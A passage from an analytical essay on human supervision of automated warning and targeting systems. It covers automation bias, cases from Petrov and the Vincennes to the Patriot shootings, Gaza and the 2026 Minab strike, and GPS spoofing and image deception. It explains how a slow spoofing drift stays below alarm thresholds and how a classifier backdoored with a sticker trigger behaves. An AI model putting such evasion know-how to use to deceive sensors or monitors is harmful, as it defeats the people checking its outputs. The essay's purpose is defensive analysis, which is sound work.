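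Training can include machine failures as well as normal operation. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues taught engineering students to use a diagnostic aid for a simulated life-support system. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but still not completely. This result and Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggest that practice with failures helps more than a warning to stay alert, but does not eliminate overreliance on the machine.

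Another option is to divide the work. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how one team in a US military research programme on drone swarms settled on five roles over five large field experiments. A commander set the aims and followed events on a screen without directing the swarm. An operator turned the plan into commands, an engineer watched the condition of the vehicles, and a field operations officer and support staff filled the other roles. This leaves the commander free to think about the mission. The team arrived at the arrangement through experience, not by testing it against other ways of organising the same people.

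Civil aviation researchers are studying teams of remote pilots who share a larger number of aircraft. Sharing can relieve a pilot who has two problems at once, but *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* notes that the pilots must then switch between aircraft and tasks. Each handover takes time because the new pilot has to build situation awareness from the start. A second person is also a weak check if both people look at the same screen, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that teams show automation bias just as individuals do.

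### Comparing whole arrangements

People would not necessarily do better without the machine. The cadets misidentified almost a quarter of the practice aircraft with no adviser and no time pressure, and the civilians misidentified nearly half. A supervisor can correct a machine's error, but can also make a mistake when the machine is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner after misreading information that their equipment displayed correctly. In 2003, by contrast, Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft that their system had misidentified.

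Comparing complete arrangements of people, software, displays and rules is therefore more useful than asking whether people suffer from automation bias. Testers could run the same simulated raids, with airliners among the missiles, against the battery's manual, veto and automatic modes, and count both the missiles that get through and the aircraft shot down by mistake.

Suppose the computer classifies 1,000 tracks and gets 50 wrong. The crew corrects half of those errors, but also overrules the computer in 4 per cent of the 950 cases where it was right. That removes 25 errors and adds 38, so the total rises from 50 to 63. On accuracy alone, the battery should run without its crew. But the crew would have saved hundreds of lives if most of the 25 corrected errors involved airliners mistaken for missiles, and most of the 38 new ones involved letting unarmed drones pass.

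## Five cases of people supervising automated warning and targeting

The officers and crews in these five cases worked under real pressure, unlike volunteers in an experiment, who know that nobody will die if they get an answer wrong. The evidence about the cases is uneven. One has second-by-second recordings, while much of the account of two others comes from unnamed sources.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

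Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Oko satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker near Moscow that monitored the satellites. He later told the BBC that his screen had turned bright red. According to RFE/RL, his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command. Tension was already high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board less than four weeks earlier.

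Petrov had only minutes to check the warning. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, explains that the system was meant to give Soviet leaders a few extra minutes to decide whether to respond, so any time Petrov spent checking left them less time to decide.

Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. His main reason, according to Physics Today, was that the United States would have started a nuclear war with a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. The radar evidence was weak at first, because radars would have detected real missiles some minutes later than the satellites. His early judgement therefore depended mostly on how he expected an American attack to look.

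The Soviet Union never published an inquiry. The usual explanation, repeated in bad.technology's *The Petrov Incident*, is that the satellites registered sunlight as missile launches. Most of what is known about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later. It is also uncertain what would have happened if he had passed on the warning, since his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond and might have shared his doubts.

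### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. The ship's Aegis combat system detected the airliner 47 nautical miles (about 87 kilometres) away and tracked it correctly. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's tapes, which recorded the radar data and the buttons operators pressed.

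The crew first misidentified the aircraft. An operator queried it with a device that picks up coded radio replies and saw a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, although the airliner was sending only a civilian code. The investigators concluded that the operator had left the device set to the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so a military aircraft on the ground may have answered instead. The operator announced a possible F-14. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Captain William Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the F-14 label stayed.

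The crew then got the altitude wrong:

| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the ship's data | What a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nautical miles | 10,000 feet and climbing | Descending |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| When the missiles hit, at 8 nautical miles | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

Some of these recollections were muddled. The investigators found that one crew member's figure of 7,800 feet was the altitude of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the missiles hit. But a petty officer had also reported, eventually shouting, a falling altitude over the ship's internal circuit before Rogers fired.

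The large screens that the senior officers watched could not show altitude as it changed. The altitude appeared on small readouts at individual consoles, including one directly in front of Rogers's chief adviser on air threats, who didn't check it. He said he "had no reason to doubt" the people making the reports.

Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire, and had less than a minute to make the final decision. He had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but held back because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The aircraft kept coming and did not answer the ship's radio warnings. Rogers then turned the firing key, and two missiles destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

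The investigators could not fully explain the reports of a descent. They suggested that the petty officer might have read out distances that others took for altitudes, or confused the two numbers himself. Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he believed he was watching an attack, he unconsciously made the evidence fit that belief.

The tapes may also explain why the Vincennes misreported the airliner's speed. The airliner's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131, and a British ship later used the old number for a strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. About two minutes before the launch, an operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was about 385. The similar speeds may be a coincidence, and the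 investigators ruled out a related mix-up in which two aircraft shared the number 4131.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had settled the issue, because so much else suggested an attack. The investigators wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his system's data.

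The captain of a second American ship, USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, which lends some support to that view. But his ship was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe had initially told the public the aircraft was diving, so the first official account repeated the crew's mistake. The Navy planned to improve the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, but it disciplined nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe also placed the main blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. That verdict deserves some caution because the American military was investigating itself and had no flight recorder or wreckage from Iran.

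### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* says that the battery had wrongly identified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. To identify such a missile, the battery's computer checked for a matching flight path and the absence of a coded radio reply. The Tornado was descending towards the airfield, and its equipment for sending the reply had probably lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working normally (FlightGlobal, 2004).

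The Patriot crew therefore saw what appeared to be a missile coming down towards their radar, and had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal adds that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which here means that it was operating alone, without its full communications equipment, not that it fired by itself. The crew could not readily compare the track with information from headquarters or other radars. They fired, following their rules for self-defence.

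Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the misidentification was the immediate cause but several other factors contributed. The board of inquiry criticised the computer's criteria as too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. It also criticised the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the training. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats and had little practice at spotting false alarms.

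Another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy fighter on 2 April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, according to Fox News, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the fighter's pilot attacked a radar in response.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. The task force also criticised the poor performance of the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force as "puzzled" that the known identification problem had never received a robust fix.

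Largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, makes sense against a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few ballistic missiles. Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system* reports that Patriot engaged all nine that threatened the areas it protected. Coalition aircraft, meanwhile, flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system misclassified only one sortie in 20,000 as a missile, about two friendly aircraft would appear as targets.

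Giving operators a larger role would help only if they had other information to check the computer against. The operators who shot down the Tornado were already in the loop, and spending longer looking at the same wrong label might have changed little, especially given automation bias.

### Target-proposing software in Gaza

During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israeli army used software to propose targets. Lavender reportedly marked people as suspected militants, while the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposed buildings. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, drawing on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, summarises the report and the Israeli army's reply.

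According to Abraham's sources, Lavender at one point marked as many as 37,000 people and was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This check could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male civilian with a militant's name or old phone.

The army acknowledged that Lavender existed but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said such systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it" and called the published figures baseless. It also said its directives require analysts to examine targets independently.

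The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. Records of how long each officer had a file open, and what else the officer consulted, could help show whether officers carried out the required examination, but neither those records nor any official inquiry into the software's use is public.

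If Abraham's figures are right, one officer could approve the entire list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts, and roughly 3,700 of the people on it would be there by mistake. The Cove rightly argues that armies need a clear procedure whether the review lasts 20 seconds or 200, but the length of the review still matters for judging the supervision. An officer could open a file and look for a second source in 200 seconds, while 20 seconds is barely enough to read a summary.

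### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with help from the Maven Smart System, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long people spent reviewing each target, because many people work in parallel and staff can prepare targets well in advance. Former officials still told O'Connor that people may be unable to keep up with such systems.

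On the first morning, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab, according to a reconstruction by the Associated Press (2026). Estimates of the death toll range from 157 (a UN mission's report) to 182 (Iranian state media). Amnesty International says the school building was once part of an adjoining Revolutionary Guards compound and is concerned that US forces may have relied on outdated intelligence.

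Much less is certain about what the software showed and what people saw. American officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to human error. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic's model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets.

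Three sources later told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school. If these accounts are correct, part of the system held the right information, unlike in the Tornado case, but people failed to act on it. The reports don't establish what part, if any, AI played in selecting the school or ranking it as a target.

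Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). His belief is plausible because US doctrine leaves the decision to commanders, but it does not show what the commander knew.

Older figures on Maven's accuracy do not explain the strike either. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects and human analysts 84 per cent. The software may have changed a lot since then. A program could also recognise every building in an image without detecting that one had become a school.

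Lack of time is a poor excuse on the available evidence. The United States chose when to start the war, and the school was a fixed site, so staff could probably have checked recent satellite images beforehand. They might not have had time if someone added the site at the last moment, but it is not publicly known whether that happened.

The Pentagon assigned its inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that Central Command had declined to say whether AI played a role. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) described growing pressure from Congress. By October, the Pentagon planned to wait until after the November elections to release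 the findings, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). They were still not public in early December.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Was the data wrong or misread? | Did the person have an independent source? | Was there time? | Could the person say no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov | Wrong | Ground radar, but only after some minutes | A few minutes | Yes, though his orders were to pass on the warning |
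| Vincennes | Altitude correct but misreported; identity code matched to the wrong aircraft | Yes, though the crew did not use the nearby ship's assessment | About four minutes, with less than one for the final decision | Yes, and Rogers had already held fire once |
| Patriot (Tornado) | Wrong | Very little | About one minute | Yes, but rules and training favoured firing |
| Gaza | Disputed | Disputed | Reportedly 20 seconds, which the army denies | Yes, on the army's account |
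| Minab school | Reportedly out of date | Reportedly, in the form of alerts and an analyst's note | Probably | Yes, under US doctrine |

In every case a person had at least some formal power to refuse. The Vincennes and Tornado cases show that this power alone does not prevent disaster. The Vincennes case also shows that accurate sensors are not enough, because the correct altitude was on a readout within the adviser's sight.

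Petrov and the crew of the Vincennes interpreted signals in much the same way, in the light of what they expected. Petrov expected an American attack to involve a barrage, so five missiles looked wrong to him. The crew had received warnings of an Iranian attack over the holiday weekend and knew that F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, so an approaching aircraft looked like part of that attack. Petrov's expectation happened to be right and the crew's was wrong, so his case doesn't show that supervisors should trust their instincts.

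These five cases cannot show how often supervisors catch errors, or whether people do better than machines. They are famous because something went badly wrong or nearly did. A crew that correctly ignores a false track, or correctly trusts a real one, rarely leaves a public record, and even Petrov's decision remained secret until the 1990s. To estimate how often supervision works, researchers would need recordings of ordinary watches as detailed as the tapes from the Vincennes.

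## False sensor inputs and why supervisors miss them

The crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had wrong information on their screen by accident. An enemy can put wrong information there on purpose, in four main ways:

- Jamming drowns out a signal with radio noise, so that a receiver can no longer use it.
- Spoofing feeds a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real.
- A deceptive image is a pattern, object or disguise that makes a classifier (software that sorts images into categories) give the wrong label, even though the camera works properly.
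- Corrupted training data, also called data poisoning, plants the error in the classifier before anyone uses it.

Pilots usually notice jamming at once because equipment that needs the signal stops working. Spoofing is riskier because it is harder to detect, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), which the airline trade association IATA wrote for its members. News reports and ship-tracking companies often call both "jamming", so their figures tend to mix the two.

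### Why a receiver accepts a false signal

A satellite-navigation receiver measures how long signals from at least four satellites took to arrive and calculates its position from those times. GPS is the American system, and GNSS is the general term for all such systems. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground. Civilian signals use a public format, and the ordinary civilian GPS signal carries no signature to prove that it came from a satellite. If someone transmits a stronger signal in the same format, the receiver will usually follow it. Armed forces have encrypted signals, which are much harder to imitate.

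A sudden jump in position is easy to catch because navigation software compares each reading with a prediction and can raise an alarm if the gap is too large. A gradual shift gets past this check because each prediction starts from the last estimate, which already contains most of the false shift. Suppose the software takes one reading a second and moves its estimate 0.3 of the way towards it, as in the earlier rangefinder example. If the false position drifts by 0.5 metres a second, the gap settles at 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.7 metres. An alarm set at 10 metres never sounds, although the estimate is almost 300 metres out after ten minutes.

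### The Texas tests and the drone that Iran captured

In June 2012, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin spoofed their own small drone at White Sands Missile Range, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) reports that the drone was hovering about 18 metres up when false signals from 620 metres away took over its GPS receiver. The signals made the drone appear to be rising, so its autopilot flew it down. A safety pilot stood by to keep it under control.

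The drone also had an altimeter that did not depend on GPS, and its software ignored GPS height readings. But the software still used GPS for vertical speed, which was enough to corrupt its height estimate. An independent sensor gives little protection if software blends its readings with false ones. The researchers also found that crashing a drone this way is much easier than steering it precisely.

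Interest in GPS spoofing had grown after December 2011, when Iran captured a CIA surveillance drone with only minor damage. An Iranian engineer said that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators and then spoofed its GPS, so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. Some experts speculated that it might have switched to civilian signals if Iran had jammed the military ones. Neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had explained the capture when WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* appeared in 2012. The Texas test makes spoofing of civilian drones credible, but it is not evidence about what happened over Iran.

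The same laboratory moved on to a ship in June 2013. *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, by Bhatti and Humphreys, describes the experiment aboard the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht sailing in the Mediterranean. False signals made the yacht appear to drift sideways at half a metre a second, as if a current were pushing it. The captain steered to correct the drift shown on the display, which took the yacht off its planned track. Once the error reached 200 metres, the researchers raised the false drift to two metres a second. They stopped the drift at 700 metres, which left the yacht on a course parallel to its planned track.

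Everyone aboard could feel the yacht turn, but "the chart display and the crew saw only a straight line", said Todd Humphreys, who led the laboratory, according to Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course*. The spoofing set off no alarms on the navigation equipment, according to the university's account (UT Austin). The gyrocompass did not rely significantly on GPS, so it showed the true heading. But at 15 knots, holding a course against a sideways current of half a metre a second takes a correction of only about four degrees, so the compass reading looked ordinary. The instrument that measures speed through the water was out of order.

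The captain had agreed to the experiment, so it does not show how an unsuspecting crew would behave. A detector that Bhatti and Humphreys later ran on the recorded data provides better evidence. It compared GPS with the compass and the yacht's assumed speed. It missed the slow stage completely, but it raised the alarm in time during the fast stage in four of five runs, which differed only in when the detector made its checks.

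### How common interference has become

Aircraft in IATA's data programme lost GPS 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 times in 2024 and, according to provisional figures, 57.1 times in 2025. The counts come from onboard recordings, so they are more reliable than crew reports, but they cover only lost signals and exclude false ones.

Spoofing may still be growing quickly. According to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026), reported jamming rose by 67 per cent and spoofing by 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ quotes the same percentages but does not assign them separately to jamming and spoofing, so the split is uncertain. RTÉ also cites reports that more than 700 flights in Gulf air corridors had experienced suspected spoofing by March 2026. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), listed 49 affected airspace regions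 for the 30 days to 25 November 2026 and marked ten of them, from Tallinn to Bangkok, for spoofing.

The ship-tracking company Windward counted an average of 972 ships a day affected by interference in the Gulf region in mid-June 2025, and more than 1,650 on 7 March 2026, a week into the Iran war. UKMTO, the British naval office that takes reports from merchant ships, found fewer reports of interference that summer than in March (*Voluntary Reporting Area Overview*, 2026). But detected traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was also about 90 per cent below normal, so far fewer ships were there to report it. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that by November jamming was again affecting up to 1,000 ships a day, and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

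Linking interference to a particular accident is harder. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025, and the law firm HFW repeats a report that someone had spoofed the ship's GPS. The shipping association BIMCO treats the link between spoofing and a Red Sea grounding that month as an allegation.

Far fewer public figures exist for satellites. Major General Paul Tedman, the head of UK Space Command, told the BBC in October 2025 that Russia was trying to jam British military satellites every week. Such jamming mainly threatens the messages the satellites carry, rather than causing a spacecraft to miscalculate its position.

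### Deceptive images outside the laboratory

Attacks on image classifiers often work less well on the road than in the laboratory. In 2025 Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on the traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars. Some worked every time against a particular function, but most did much worse than earlier studies had suggested. One likely reason is that many of these cars store a sign once they have recognised it, so an attacker trying to hide the sign has to prevent recognition throughout the car's approach.

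Armed forces have used simpler tricks. Russia has laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, and in 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said this makes it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. It is not publicly known whether the tyres have saved any aircraft. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden copies of rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles.

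The tyres and the wooden launchers need different kinds of supervision. A person looking at the picture can still see a bomber under the tyres, but a good wooden launcher can fool both people and software.

Corrupted training data can be harder to find, because the classifier may behave normally in almost every test. In 2017 Tianyu Gu and colleagues trained a classifier that read road signs well but mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed limit sign. There is no well-documented public case of an enemy doing this to a weapon.

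### The shared-input argument

The Texas tests suggest a general argument about human approval:

1. Software computes the supervisor's display from the same inputs as the machine's decision.
2. If those inputs are false, the display and the decision agree with each other.
3. A supervisor who has only the display therefore sees nothing wrong.
4. To find the error, the supervisor needs another source and time to consult it.

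Approval therefore adds no independent check against false inputs unless the person has both.

Whether the display and the decision share inputs depends on the equipment. A ship's crew has a gyrocompass, radar, an echo sounder and windows, none of which needs GPS for its basic job. But the UK's Royal Institute of Navigation surveyed more than 300 captains and found that builders had connected GNSS receivers to radars, radios, speed logs and clocks, many of which do not need them, according to GPS World's *RIN report*. Other ships are not an independent source either, because a spoofed ship broadcasts its false position to its neighbours' screens, according to *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) from UT Austin's Radionavigation Lab.

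Some false inputs produce displays that are clearly wrong. *Ships' Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that in May 2026 tracking data put about 120 ships in a circle inland from Abu Dhabi, apparently doing nearly 50 knots without going anywhere. Anyone can reject that without a second instrument. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) describes false tracks that are harder to reject, in which ships seemed to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. The shared-input argument is therefore strongest when an attacker takes care to make the false data believable.

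Images are a partial exception. A person who sees the original picture has the same input as the classifier but processes it differently, so they may recognize a disguised bomber or a stop sign with a sticker that the classifier gets wrong. They lose this advantage if the display shows only the classifier's label, such as "truck".

Supervisors can also check sensor data against general knowledge, as Petrov did, but an enemy who knows what a crew expects can create false inputs that match.

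People may not use a second source of information even when they have one. In 1995 the GPS antenna cable on the cruise ship Royal Majesty accidentally came loose, and the crew did not notice when the system switched to estimating the ship's position from its compass and speed. As the ship approached Nantucket, the displayed position was wrong by 31 kilometres. The crew could see evidence of the error outside, but Bhatti and Humphreys recount that they mistook one buoy for another, dismissed the absence of a second, and kept trusting the display even after a lookout saw blue and white water ahead. The ship ran aground minutes later.

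Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, tested 30 student pilots with false navigation data. The pilots spent about 71 per cent of their observed viewing time on the main flight data, most of it on the display that carried the false readings. They took 46.7 seconds on average to respond, with the most experienced group about ten seconds faster than the beginners. All of them seem to have assumed at first that an instrument had failed. The results are only a rough guide, because the simulator falsified airspeed, which a real light aircraft measures from air pressure, not GPS, and left out the warning systems and air traffic controllers that might have helped.

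People do better when they are asked to check and given a suitable source. In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (2019), Elfar, Zhu and colleagues had 36 people supervise simulated drones, some of which reported false positions. When the software prompted them, the operators compared a drone's camera picture with the map at its reported location. They were right in roughly 83 per cent of 641 checks. Those who compared road patterns were wrong 15 per cent of the time, and those who used terrain or landmarks about 20 per cent. This supports the idea that a second source restores some of the value of supervision, although in a real attack the operators would not be prompted by the attacker to check.

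Supervisors may not have time to consult a second source. The air-defence crew in the earlier example has 55 seconds to decide about one missile. If the crew took as long as the student pilots to respond to something odd, they would have eight seconds left to identify it. With five missiles and 11 seconds for each, they would have no time left. The comparison is loose because pilots do a different task, but the crew would need the second source already on the screen.

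Human approval still has some value, because this argument concerns only errors that come in through the sensors. A supervisor who cannot tell that a track is false can still refuse to fire because the wreckage would fall on a town.

### Why most spoofing alarms would be false

An automatic alarm could tell the crew when to suspect a track, but it will often be wrong if spoofing is rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of tracks are false, that the alarm catches 90 per cent of those, and that it also goes off for 5 per cent of the genuine ones. Out of 10,000 tracks, 100 are false and the alarm catches 90. It also sounds for 495 of the 9,900 genuine tracks:

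share of alarms that are right = 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15 per cent

The alarm is still useful. A track that sets it off is 15 times as likely to be false as an average one, and only about one in 900 of the tracks that don't set it off is false. But a crew that investigates every alarm will find nothing wrong more than five times out of six, and at 30 seconds each, the 585 checks would take nearly five hours.

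The result depends heavily on how common spoofing is and how often the alarm misfires:

| Situation | Alarms that are right | False tracks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of tracks false, 5% false-alarm rate | 15% | 90% |
| 1% false, 0.9% false-alarm rate | 50% | 90% |
| 20% false, 5% false-alarm rate | 82% | 90% |
| 1% false, and two independent alarms must both sound | 77% | 81% |

The same equipment can therefore be a nuisance in peacetime and valuable in a war zone. Requiring two alarms to agree helps a lot, but only if they fail for unrelated reasons. Two detectors that read the same receiver would give results much closer to the first row than the last.

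People who hear frequent false alarms learn to ignore real ones. In aviation, a spoofed position can already trigger an aircraft's terrain warning to pull up when no mountain is near. The effects EASA lists include steep climbs made without coordinating with air traffic control. These climbs may take the aircraft towards others, but pilots who have learned to ignore the warning may hit a mountain when it is real. Durieux and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people's trust in an aircraft system fell after a simulated attack on it. Some loss of trust is reasonable, but an attacker also benefits if a crew stops trusting equipment that works.

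Designers can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but this leaves less time to act. A slow attack gives the crew more time but is harder to detect. Bhatti and Humphreys calculated how often their detector should check for an attack on a ship if one false alarm a month is acceptable. With a safety margin of three kilometres, the best interval was about 100 minutes, and the worst kind of slow attack still carried the ship past the margin undetected about two-thirds of the time. With the yacht's margin of 200 metres, the best interval was about four minutes, and the attack succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. With a margin of seven kilometres, the ship was almost always safe.

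### Signed signals and cross-checks

Europe's Galileo system has offered signed navigation messages on its free civilian service since July 2025. Each message comes with a code that a receiver can check only with a key the satellites broadcast about half a minute later, so an attacker who does not have the key in time cannot forge the code. The signature covers the message's content, such as the satellite's orbit and clock, but not the signal's exact arrival time, so an attacker may still mislead a receiver by rebroadcasting genuine signals with a delay. Signatures also do not prevent jamming.

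Airlines would also have to replace or upgrade their aircraft's GPS receivers before Galileo's signatures could help. Humphreys said in March 2026 that no aircraft then flying had a built-in GPS receiver that could read anything but the original civilian GPS signal (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference*, 2026). Signed navigation signals would not protect the air-defence battery from false radar echoes either.

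A receiver can also detect spoofing by checking the direction signals come from, since real navigation satellites are spread across the sky and a single spoofer transmits from one place. In June 2014 the engineer Mark Psiaki tested this kind of detector aboard the White Rose of Drachs, and it alerted the crew to an attack by Humphreys's group, according to IEEE Spectrum. This is more encouraging than the 2013 result on the same yacht, because the detector can work before the ship goes off course. It can need extra antennas, which are easier to fit on a ship than on a small drone.

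Independent sensors are a more general safeguard. For a ship near land, Bhatti and Humphreys expect the biggest improvement to come from comparing radar echoes of the coast and buoys with the chart, although tides and poor charts make the match unreliable. A drone can compare its camera view with a map. For the battery, the second radar suggested earlier would help most if its data reached the crew without passing through the computer that had accepted the false track.

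Consistency checks cost less because they use existing equipment. Software can reject a report that places a ship on land, moving at 50 knots. It can also check whether the measured distances between neighbouring drones match their reported positions. But if an attacker shifts every drone's reported position by the same amount, the distances still match. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) describes this as a structural blind spot and suggests "absolute anchors" as a defence. A landmark at a known location, for example, would reveal the shift.

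When sources disagree, the machine needs a safe default. Shepard and colleagues recommended that civilian drones detect spoofing and switch to a way of flying without GPS. The Royal Majesty had such a fallback, but it made matters worse because nobody noticed that the ship was using it. An attacker can also trigger a default deliberately. If a drone abandons its attack whenever its sensors disagree, the enemy can stop the attack by making them disagree, though an abandoned attack usually does less harm to civilians than an attack on the wrong target. The air-defence battery has no harmless default, because holding fire spares an airliner but lets a real missile through. Rules for automatic aborts have to account for these differences.

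### Which defences a spacecraft can carry

Spacecraft controllers are especially exposed to the shared-input problem because they cannot observe the craft directly. Most of what they know comes from measurements the craft sends down. Ground radars and telescopes can provide an independent measurement of its position, but it may arrive hours later.

| Defence | Can a spacecraft carry it? |
|---|---|
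| Signed navigation signals | Yes in low orbit, with a suitable receiver, but they are no use at Mars |
| Antennas that check signal direction | Yes, though the extra mass and cost are a burden on small satellites |
| Independent sensors | Yes, but star trackers measure orientation, not position, and cameras and lasers help with position only near another object |
| Consistency checks | Yes, and they should work better than at sea |
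| Safe default | Usually, though not during a manoeuvre that the craft must complete |

Consistency checks should work better in orbit, where there are no currents. The yacht's false drift was believable because the sea often pushes ships sideways at half a metre a second. A satellite at 550 kilometres meets very little air, and its computer has a record of when its thrusters fired. If its reported speed changes by half a metre a second without a thruster firing, the reading is almost certainly wrong. The check is weaker just after a manoeuvre, when the software's estimate of the thrust is less certain.

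The inspection satellite can also compare its laser rangefinder's reading with the distance it calculates from satellite navigation and the dead satellite's tracked orbit. Orbit predictions for debris may be wrong by hundreds of metres, so this comparison could reveal a large false shift during the approach but not a small one in the last 30 metres. There, the satellite would do better to compare the laser reading with its cameras, which measure distance in a different way, and to back off if they disagreed.

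## What "meaningful human control" requires

"Meaningful human control" is the usual term for the demand that people keep enough knowledge of, power over and responsibility for a use of force for it to count as theirs. An operator who approves a strike after carefully checking a false radar picture is in the loop, but does not meet this demand because they have little control over what the weapon hits.

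### How a campaign group coined the phrase

In 2011 a UK Ministry of Defence doctrine note described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. The note said that letting the drone fire by itself would be "only a small technical step" and would be legal if the system properly assessed the rules of war. Two years later a defence minister, Lord Astor, told Parliament that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control".

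Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), by a British group that campaigns on weapons law, complained that the government had never explained what it meant by control. Someone sets at least a few parameters for any weapon, so a bare promise of human control excludes almost nothing. The group called instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with at least three requirements:

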